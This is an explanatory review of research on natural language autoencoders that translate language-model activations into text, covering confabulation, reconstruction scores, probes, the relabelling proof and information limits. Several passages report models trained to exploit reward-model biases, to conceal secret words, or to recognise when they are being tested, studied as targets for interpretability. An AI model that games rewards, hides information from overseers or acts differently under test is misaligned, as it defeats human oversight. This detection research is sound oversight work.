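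The false claims usually have some connection to the text. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes. They also recommend giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because they found that these were more likely to be true.

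*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One language model checked the claims in each autoencoder's description against the original text. Another was given only the description and had to answer questions about the text and choose its true continuation from ten candidates.

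| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even if most of its claims are wrong. In one of Chalnev's examples, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The name and the objects are wrong, but a reader could still use the description to pick the right continuation out of ten, since the other nine are probably not about a woman giving things away.

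The figures for false claims may be somewhat too high. Descriptions often include guesses about what comes next, and a guess can match the model's predictions even if nothing in the text so far supports it. But this wouldn't explain many of the errors. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in turn. The last two surnames look like distorted versions of the true one, so the activation may have contained some of its spelling.

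Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. Zhang and Turner found that the average truth score of claims for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of confabulation stayed flat, but they used much larger Claude models and a different judge, so both findings could be right.

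The descriptions became more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give different answers to a question, just as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to who lent the book. After the warm start, a text's own description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other text's description did. A few hundred steps later, the ratio was between three and eleven.

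Both teams found that writing quality falls during training. The reward doesn't depend on writing quality or truth, and a repetitive or contradictory description can still help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated false claims, which suggests that a related falsehood can help the reconstructor.

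In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for claims that a language model judged correct. Using this reward throughout training made false claims rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, one description went from naming the wrong university to mentioning a "likely university setting". Using the reward only for the last 50 steps made the claims considerably more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

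### What an FVE of 0.7 means

An FVE of 0.7 means the average squared error is 30 per cent of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the mean activation. It doesn't mean the text expresses 70 per cent of the model's ideas.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the average squared error of 0.15 in the earlier example corresponds to a cosine of 0.925, or an angle of about 22 degrees. If the activations had been more alike, so that always guessing the mean gave an error of only 0.1, the same FVE would correspond to about 10 degrees. Comparing FVEs from different models or layers therefore requires knowing how much the activations vary in each.

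A high FVE is also possible with very little interpretation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They compared it with an autoencoder whose verbaliser received the activations at 12 consecutive positions, which reached about 0.8. This autoencoder's descriptions quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the standard autoencoder.

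The standard descriptions also depend heavily on the most recent words. Those for the open models typically have three paragraphs, the last of which describes the final token. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two had little effect. When they trained an autoencoder to write only the last paragraph, it reached an FVE of 0.67, against 0.70 for the full version. The first two paragraphs contribute least to the score, but they may be the most interesting to a reader who wants to know what the model is thinking.

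Activations can also vary much more in one direction than in all others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a sparse autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the largest direction. That direction accounts for so much of the total variance that reconstructing it well hides errors in the others. Natural language autoencoders partly avoid this problem by scaling every activation to length 1, but a few directions can still dominate the score.

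Some information can't improve the score. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful statement. They also built a version that rewards such statements by measuring how much the description helps to recover the activation from a noisy copy. In Gemma-3-12B, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78 to 61 per cent, and the descriptions remained about as useful.

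One can test whether the missing part affects the model's predictions by replacing the activations with their reconstructions and letting the model continue. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes this test for sparse autoencoders. The score is 1 if the model predicts the next token as well as it did with the real activations, and 0 if it does no better than with the mean activation. For example, if the loss is 2 with the real activations, 5 with the mean and 2.6 with the reconstructions, the score is (5 − 2.6) / (5 − 2) = 0.8. In the earlier test on GPT-4, a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions made the model much worse, which is a reason to expect that small errors can matter.

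Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole activation at the couplet's line break with the reconstruction from the "mouse" text, rather than adding a direction to it. This did not change Opus 4.6's behavior. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan. The text can therefore carry enough information to control a specific choice, at least in one model and at the right layer. The failure in Opus is harder to interpret, because the model may also store its plan at other layers or positions. Neither result measures how much the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction matters in general.

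Bazzani and Mossing provide less direct evidence. They tested whether their autoencoders' descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and whether they revealed the period in which a book was written. Both scores rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, while the reconstruction kept improving. The verbaliser seems to have replaced information that a reader would want with information that helped the reconstructor more.

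### Text compared with probes

A linear probe offers a more direct way to see what the text leaves out. Chalnev trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and compared them with a language model that answered the same questions from the descriptions. The results for the activation at the last token were:

| Question | Probe | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
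| Is the person a man or a woman? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe did better than the text in every comparison, though only slightly on the topic. On the language, the text did no better than chance. Chalnev suspected this was because the verbaliser had trained only on English, and adding other languages raised its score to 78.5 per cent. In arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a probe always identified the first digit of the answer from the activation, but the verbaliser left that digit out of about half its descriptions.

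The comparison favours probes in that each probe is trained on labelled examples of a single question, whereas a description of at most 128 tokens has to serve for every question anyone might ask. A probe is the better tool for someone who already knows what to look for, but a description may suggest things to look for.

Probes also do better than descriptions on at least one question about the model's own processing. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to find out whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could be used to predict this from the activation. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader could infer little about its influence from them.

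Bazzani and Mossing also found that better training did not help their descriptions reveal whether a hint had misled a model. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probes make this less likely, although the two studies used different models and kinds of hint.

Denamganaï also tested how much detail survives. A reader of the descriptions could usually identify which conversation an activation came from. The reader then had to choose between a true account of the conversation and fluent alternatives with one or two false details. A language model scored 12 with the Qwen descriptions and about 25 with the Gemma ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than reading a random description and 100 is perfect. It scored 92 to 100 when given the conversation itself.

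Descriptions can still reveal things that the model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The text did contain the information, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could often infer it from the text alone. Qwen had apparently extracted some of this information but couldn't use it in its answers, just as a model can use the tense of a passage without having the word "past" in J-space.

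### The choice of layer

A verbaliser usually reads one layer, and other layers may hold different information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its developers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model biases in general. One for a layer two-thirds of the way up often named particular biases without mentioning reward-model biases as a category.

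Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect in models trained to conceal a secret word. For six of the words, their verbaliser revealed the secret more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer, even though they had trained it only on layer 24. They then trained a verbaliser on activations from 28 layers, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. This version recovered those words more often and did about as well as the original, or better, on their other tests.

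### Describing the difference between two activations

If activations combine by addition, a verbaliser should also be able to describe their sums and differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this in October 2026 using Anthropic's autoencoders for four open models. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man", which gave a vector that no text had produced.

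At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the fourth word of the analogy, such as "queen". They often mentioned the two added words but almost never the subtracted one. The verbaliser might have produced "queen" by association with "woman", so the researchers looked separately at cases where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the fourth. In those cases, descriptions of the combined vector still contained the fourth word 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

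The mapping from activations to text therefore preserves addition and subtraction fairly well, at least for single words. This is better evidence that activations have reusable parts than that they have a grammar, because a plain sum can't represent who did what to whom.

Differences between activations can also show what extra training has changed in a model. The researchers used 20 versions of each model, each trained to conceal a different word. They gave the original and the altered model the same prompt and subtracted one activation from the other at the same position. Descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most versions, often at positions before the user's message began. Some successes were misleading, because the descriptions included "book" for nearly every version, whatever its secret word.

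The autoencoders had trained only on ordinary activations, so the researchers trained two of them further on differences, with an extra reward for naming the right word. On words held out of this training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9 to 36 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 6 to 10 per cent for Gemma-3-12B.

The method did less well when the change was a general tendency. In three models trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, an AI investigator had to work out what the training had done. Its reports averaged 2.7 out of 5 with the autoencoder's descriptions and 3.2 with an activation oracle. An investigator that could only question the models averaged 1.8. A method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering did best, at 3.6. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with the style and format of a text, such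 as a blog article, and to mention the subject of the advice only in passing, so the investigator mistook the style for the main finding.

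## When a translation of an activation is correct

Someone who knows both French and English can check a translation between them, but nobody can read activations directly, so researchers need another way to decide whether a description of an activation is correct.

Researchers have used or proposed at least three standards for a correct translation. Work on natural language autoencoders uses reconstruction, which counts a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Research on communicating agents in 2017 used belief, which requires the text to leave a listener with the same beliefs as the original vector would. Denamganaï proposes discrimination, which requires the text to let a reader tell true statements about the model from false ones.

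A translation can meet one standard and fail another, because a model may be able to rebuild a vector almost perfectly from a text that gives a human reader no true information.

### Swapping the meanings of words

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. The proof uses a relabelling, which is a rule that replaces every possible text with a different one and never gives two texts the same replacement, so that another rule can reverse it. Exchanging "dog" and "cat" wherever they occur is a simple example. The steps are:

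1. Take a trained verbaliser and reconstructor. Given an activation, the verbaliser writes a text *z*, and the reconstructor turns *z* into a vector.
2. Change the verbaliser so that it relabels each text before writing it. It now writes σ(*z*) instead of *z*.
3. Change the reconstructor so that it reverses the relabelling before it reads. It turns σ(*z*) back into *z*, and then turns *z* into the same vector as before.
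4. The new pair therefore gives the same reconstruction as the old pair for every activation. Any score that depends only on the activations and their reconstructions, such as the FVE, stays exactly the same.
5. A human reader does not reverse the relabelling. The reader takes σ(*z*) as ordinary English, in which it makes different claims from *z*.

Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for a text about a dog and (0, 1) for a text about a cat, and both are equally common. The verbaliser writes "dog" or "cat", and the reconstructor turns these words into (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). The squared error is 0.08 in both cases. Always guessing the mean, (0.5, 0.5), would give an error of 0.5, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. After the swap, the verbaliser writes "cat" for the dog text and "dog" for the cat text, and the reconstructor's outputs for the two words are swapped too. The FVE is still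 0.84, but every description is false.

A higher reconstruction score would not rule out a swap of meanings, since even a perfect score would stay the same after one. But the proof doesn't show that real autoencoders swap meanings. Their training starts from ordinary English and penalises drifting away from it, so a complete swap of dogs and cats is very unlikely. Denamganaï also accepts that, in the systems training produces in practice, those that reconstruct well may tend to produce truthful text.

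Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrasing test can miss some private codes. If both "cat" and "feline" stood for dogs, replacing one with the other would leave the reconstruction as good as before.

### An autoencoder that learned from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner nearly built a real example. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the descriptions used for the warm start. For one, Claude described the important features of each text as usual. For the other, they told Claude to write nonsense that was related to the text but entirely false. For instance, for an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

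After the warm start, the autoencoder that had learned from false descriptions had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the ordinary autoencoder. By the end of training the gap had nearly closed, at 0.68 against 0.70. Yet Claude judged only 0.7 per cent of the claims made by the first autoencoder plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the ordinary one. "Plausible" here means true of the text, because nobody knows which claims are true of the model's computation.

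Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few true details. Even when Claude was trying to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the paragraph about the last word matters most for reconstruction. The second is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If texts about textiles regularly lead to false claims about fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn to associate "fishing villages" with textiles. That would be a partial version of the relabelling in the proof.

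The experiment used one small model and a fairly small set of training texts. Both autoencoders made mostly false claims, so the experiment did not test an accurate translator. It still shows that two autoencoders can reach nearly the same FVE even when one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other.

### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a reason to expect that a description can reconstruct an activation well even if part of it is false. They imagine a description with two parts. One is a list of words that the state responds to, such as "sorry", and the other is a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to locate the activation. If so, deleting the claim would leave the reconstruction just as good. Replacing it with a false one,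 such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the reconstruction score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

The part about the words designates the state, or picks it out from all the others, and the part about bad news interprets it. A translation can designate a state without interpreting it, just as a witness can describe a suspect's shirt well enough for the police to find the suspect without knowing what the suspect did.

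Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the result may not show that the score rewards truth in general. Nobody has run the same test on claims about what the model is doing, the claims that would explain its behaviour.

### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

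The relabelling proof resembles an argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit equally well, since a rabbit is never present without its parts.

Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", the speakers' answers fit "rabbit part" too. Quine concluded that several complete but incompatible translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

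In both arguments, one change cancels another. The reconstructor reverses the verbaliser's swap, just as an unusual translation of "same" makes up for an unusual translation of "gavagai". But Quine's claim is much stronger, because his rival manuals fit all the evidence about speech, while relabelling the verbaliser only preserves the reconstruction score. Anyone who compares the relabelled descriptions with the original texts will notice that they say "cat" where the texts say "dog". English words already have public meanings, which don't change when two models use the words as a code. The proof therefore shows that reconstruction alone is too little evidence to settle what an activation means, but leaves open whether better evidence could.

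Quine's problem is more serious for the activation itself, because no community of speakers gives it a public meaning. Šekrst and Geld consider a state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It could represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States.

The main reply to Quine is that the use of a word includes more than the occasions that prompt it. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that how a word combines with others also matters. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, speakers should accept "white gavagai" for a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they refuse, "rabbit" is the simpler translation. A defender of Quine could also change the translation of "white", but each such change makes the translation manual more complicated and a worse explanation of why people speak as they do.

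This reply is stronger for networks, because researchers can change an internal state and see what happens. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. We would expect this result if the state represents Texas, and it would be odd if the state represented only a group of cities. More tests can narrow the options. When swapping "France" for "China" in J-space changes a model's answers about language and continent as well as the capital, the direction probably stands for the country as a whole.

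Causal tests may still leave several interpretations possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to detect when a model believes it is being tested. Their measure changed as expected when they compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model, and made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state must track the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represented artificial-sounding prompts, or the format of benchmarks, would have changed in the same way. Telling the model in a naturally worded prompt that it is being tested might help distinguish these possibilities.

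Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and testing a sample of the second kind by intervention. For example, researchers could edit a claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. This would help filter out unsupported claims, but like the rabbit and mouse experiment, it tests the reconstructor more than the verbaliser.

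### Translation as shared belief

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) defined translation partly by how messages are used. They studied pairs of artificial agents that had learned to cooperate in games by sending each other vectors of 64 numbers, and they wanted to translate these vectors into English words and phrases. They had no examples of the same message in both languages, but they could observe which vectors the agents sent in each situation and what people wrote in similar situations.

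On their definition, the meaning of a message is the belief that it gives a listener about the speaker's situation. Before the message arrives, the listener's own context *c* makes some situations *x* more likely than others. The message *z* then changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(*x* | *z*, *c*) = p(*z* | *x*) · p(*x* | *c*) / Σ p(*z* | *x′*) · p(*x′* | *c*)

The sum runs over every possible situation *x′*. A phrase is a good translation of a vector if both lead to nearly the same belief. If the vector gives each situation a probability β(*x*) and the phrase gives it β′(*x*), the difference between the two beliefs is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

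*D* = Σ β(*x*) · log(β(*x*) / β′(*x*))

This measure is 0 when the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. Andreas and colleagues average it over the situations and contexts in which the messages are likely to occur, and choose the phrase with the lowest average.

In an example adapted slightly from theirs, a speaker has in mind a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon, each equally likely. One language has a word for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. A listener who hears "hexagon" is certain that the speaker means the hexagon. A listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon and the octagon a probability of ½ each, so *D* is log 2, or about 0.69. A listener who hears "few" gives the hexagon a probability of 0, so *D* is infinite. The best available translation of "hexagon" is therefore "many".

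Someone who cared only about what the listener does might choose a different translation. Suppose the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". "Few" always leads to the right lever for the hexagon, because the triangle is also large, while "many" doesn't tell the listener which lever to pull. Andreas and colleagues still prefer "many", because they want people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

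They also prove that this preference loses little reward when the translation is close. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average divergence is at most *D*, a rational listener who relies on the translation gets an average reward at most √(2*D*) lower than one who understands the original. A *D* of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2. The limit is uninformative for "hexagon" and "many" because it is above 1, the largest possible loss.

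They tested the method on two guessing games. Both players saw the same two colours, or the same two photographs of birds. The speaker knew which one was the target and sent a message, and the listener had to choose. A simple model took the place of the human listener, after Andreas and colleagues had checked that it agreed with real people 83 per cent of the time on colours and 77 per cent on birds. They compared their method with a more conventional one, which picks the phrase that people most often use in the situations where the agent sends the vector. The share of correct choices, which Andreas and colleagues also show in the slides for the paper, was:

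| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 100% | 95% |
| Person to simulated person, in English | 83% | 77% |
| Agent to simulated person, conventional translation | 72% | 57% |
| Agent to simulated person, matching beliefs | 86% | 75% |
| Person to agent, conventional translation | 70% | 55% |
| Person to agent, matching beliefs | 73% | 60% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The conventional method tends to choose common phrases whether or not they are informative, whereas matching beliefs can select a rare phrase that fits. On colours, the simulated person did slightly better with translated vectors than with messages from people, apparently because the agents had found a more effective way to distinguish colours and the translation preserved it.

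In a harder game, two drivers who could not see each other had to avoid a collision. A simulated person reading the translated messages picked out the speaker's situation from two options 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 45 per cent with the conventional method and 85 per cent for the agents themselves.

This standard avoids the relabelling problem because records of human play fix what the English phrases mean. If someone swapped the words for two colours, the listener would choose the wrong colour and the score would fall. But the standard requires a list of possible situations and a record of which messages occur in each. These are easy to collect when the situation is a target bird. For an activation in a language model, researchers first have to decide what *x* stands for. If it stands for the input text, the best description tells a reader which text the model was processing.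 If it stands for the model's plans or beliefs, nobody has the necessary records.

### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï set a more modest test, in which a reader uses a description to choose between a few statements. The statements were about real conversations with chatbots, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, covering its topic, its style, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then changed one or two claims in each account to produce as many as eight false versions. For example, one account mentioned a "reality-shifting adventure", and a false version mentioned a time-travelling one.

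The released autoencoder for each model described a single activation, two tokens before the end of the conversation. Various readers used this description to rank the true account and its rivals. A reader's score is the share of rivals ranked below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5.

An edited sentence may sound slightly unnatural, so a reader can sometimes spot the original without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore also gave each reader the description of a different conversation and called its score the floor. The gain is the part of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right description covers:

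gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model that read the Qwen descriptions scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12 per cent. It gained about 25 per cent from the Gemma descriptions and 92 to 100 per cent from the conversation itself. To check that the model was using the descriptions, Denamganaï added the invented word "zorblax" to both the description and the true account, and the model then chose correctly almost every time.

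The descriptions were much more useful for an easier task, in which the false options were accounts of other conversations. Almost all the readers that used the Qwen descriptions or activations gained 58 to 74 per cent. Denamganaï explains the difference by citing Anurin, who found that the released autoencoders mostly summarise their input. A rough summary is enough to tell a conversation about trademarks from one about bread, but not from a very similar one about copyright.

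Training also doesn't require the verbaliser's text to rule out similar but false accounts, because the reward only compares each reconstruction with a single activation. Denamganaï suggests adding this requirement.

Some apparent successes depended on wording alone. One reader used the autoencoder's own reconstructor to turn the description and each account into vectors, then chose the account whose vector was closest to the description's. Its gain with the Qwen descriptions was about 18 per cent, but when the true account was paraphrased, the gain fell to 2 per cent, which could be chance. The language model's gain stayed at about 12 per cent with the paraphrase, so it came from the description's content.

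Other methods did no better. Descriptions from an activation oracle for Gemma gave the language model a gain of 19 per cent, and token lists from the logit lens gave at most 7 per cent. The oracle received only the general request "Describe this text", so it might do better with specific questions.

The comparison with the whole conversation is somewhat unfair, since the descriptions come from one vector. A general-purpose probe on the Qwen activations gained only 17 per cent, and 5 per cent with the paraphrase, so some of the missing detail may be absent from the activation or present in a form that such a probe can't detect.

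### The limit that the transcript sets

No description could have contained more of the relevant information than the conversation did. Denamganaï proves this for any fact that the transcript settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. The model computes the activation from the transcript and its own weights, which don't depend on the conversation. The verbaliser then writes the description from the activation alone. Neither step can add information about the fact, so:

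information in the description ≤ information in the activation ≤ information in the transcript

This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The theorem also implies that someone who already has the transcript can learn nothing more about such a fact from the description.

The theorem is about information, not how easy that information is to use, so a description could still make a fact more obvious to a reader with limited abilities.

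The limit also doesn't apply to facts about the model that the transcript doesn't determine. Two models with different weights can have different activations on the same text, and one model's activation may reflect a secret it learned in training. Someone who knew the weights and could run the model could recompute the activation from the transcript. Anyone else may learn something from the activation that they couldn't learn from the text, which is the main reason to want a description.

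### Whether a hint caused an answer

Denamganaï tested one fact of this kind, whether a hint had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In one example, Qwen answered B without a hint but D when the prompt added that a professor thought the answer was D, so the hint caused the change. In a control prompt, the professor favoured B and Qwen still answered B. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the answer it recommends, so only the run without a hint, which no reader saw, shows which answer the hint caused.

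The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints usually pointed to a right one. A reader who knew the subject could therefore guess which kind of hint a question contained by checking whether the hinted option was right. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on a subset of questions where every hint pointed to a wrong option.

A linear probe on the activation separated the two cases moderately well. On one set of questions, it scored 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing. But none of the descriptions mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due, and no reader gained more than 8 per cent from them. They also barely helped readers identify which kind of hint the prompt contained, although the prompt stated it openly.

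This is stronger evidence against the descriptions than the test with close rivals, because the probe shows that the activation contained the information. It still covers only one kind of question and one position in the text, so a description of another token might have mentioned the hint. Researchers usually have no equivalent of the run without a hint for plans and intentions, so they can't easily build a similar test for those.

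### Whose knowledge the text conveys

A description can also contain true facts that the verbaliser supplied itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined this problem in Patchscopes and LatentQA's trained verbaliser. They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not from the model's input or by questioning the model.

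Earlier work evaluated verbalisers with six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A later control test gave the same language model the original text and the question, without any activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this control answered 64 per cent of questions correctly on average, the same as the trained verbaliser, while Patchscopes answered 38 per cent. For Ministral 8B, the control did better than both. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbaliser has learned anything about the model beyond its input.

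A second control used a model trained to recover the input text from Llama's activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. This worked at least as well as the trained verbaliser on four of the six kinds of question, so a verbaliser could get good results by reconstructing the input and then answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with home countries, favourite foods and other attributes, and trained only the model under study on these facts. In one version, the attributes matched what a person's name might suggest, and the trained verbaliser named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3 per cent, and the verbaliser's answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. When both the people and their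 attributes were pure fantasy, neither verbaliser got any answers right.

They then trained the verbaliser on the fantasy facts too, and it got 15 to 33 per cent of the answers right, depending on the attribute. But it was also right 12 to 45 per cent of the time about a model that had never learned these facts. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Still, a faithful description of that model's activations would not have contained the facts.

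The verbalisers may have failed partly because the activations contained little readable information about the fantasy attributes. A probe trained on the same activations identified those attributes only 18 to 38 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also used fairly small models and mostly question-answering tasks, and they did not test natural language autoencoders.

The best reply comes from models trained to hold secrets. Denamganaï points out that activation oracles have recovered secrets that researchers trained into a model and that appeared nowhere in its conversations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues similarly recovered secret words with autoencoders built for the unaltered models. The information could not have come from the input and is unlikely to have come from the verbaliser's own knowledge, so verbalisers can convey privileged information. However, training a model on a single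 secret may make that secret unusually prominent in its activations, and ordinary knowledge could be much harder to read.

Newer tests often have the same weakness as older ones. A 2026 benchmark by Blank and colleagues, which Denamganaï discusses, checks whether a verbaliser can find an unspoken intermediate step. For example, a model that gives the chemical symbol for element 26 presumably thinks of iron first. Blank and colleagues chose many of these tasks because they could infer the intermediate step from the prompt, so a verbaliser could infer it too.

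Li and colleagues suggest using inputs that the verbaliser and the other model would answer differently. If the verbaliser gives its own answer when given only the text, but switches to the other model's answer when given that model's activations, it probably got the answer from the activations.

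## How many distinctions a text can carry

A common argument is that even a verbaliser that never made anything up could not come close to fitting its findings into a text of reasonable length. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares a token, at about 15 bits, with an activation of 2,560 16-bit numbers, at 40,960 bits, or about 2,700 times as much. The forum post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes a similar comparison from AI 2027, a forecast of AI development, and lists it first among the reasons to expect AI systems to stop reasoning in words.

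A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so *n* bits can tell 2ⁿ possibilities apart. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, about as many as 3,900 tokens can hold. A description of 500 tokens, which is about the limit for natural language autoencoders, holds at most 8,300 bits.

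Only a text in which every token was equally likely at every position would reach that limit, and it would be gibberish. English is much more predictable. After "once upon a", a reader already expects "time", so the word carries almost no information. If a model gives a token the probability *p*, the token carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a token with a probability of one half carries 1 bit and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to measure this for 925 stories from Reddit (*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, 2026). The average was about 3.7 bits per token, which agrees with an old estimate of about 1 bit per character by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. At that rate, 500 tokens carry about 1,850 bits.

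Long texts carry even less information per token. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that web text keeps getting easier to predict as the preceding context grows to at least 10,000 characters. On these figures, storing an activation takes at least 35 times as many bits as a 500-token description in ordinary English can carry.

### Storage and information

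A bathroom scale with ten decimal places on its display doesn't measure weight any more precisely than its spring allows. In the same way, the size of an activation in storage only sets an upper limit on the information in it. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses a better formula, in which the capacity of a vector is

capacity = *d*(effective) · log₂ *B*

Here *d*(effective) is the number of coordinates that carry information and *B* is the number of distinguishable values in each. If 1,000 of the 4,096 coordinates carry information and each has four distinguishable values, the capacity is 2,000 bits, or 3 per cent of the storage. Even this is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that every combination of values can occur.

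Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a single vector as input and, without changing the model, adjusted the vector's numbers until the model could predict a chosen text. One vector was enough for 1,568 tokens from a book. It reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits, or 7 per cent of the bits used to store the vector.

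One vector held only 792 tokens of random words, but it supplied about 4,500 bits, nearly the same as for a book. The model can predict much of a book without the vector, so the vector had to supply only about 3 bits per token for books, compared with nearly 6 for random words.

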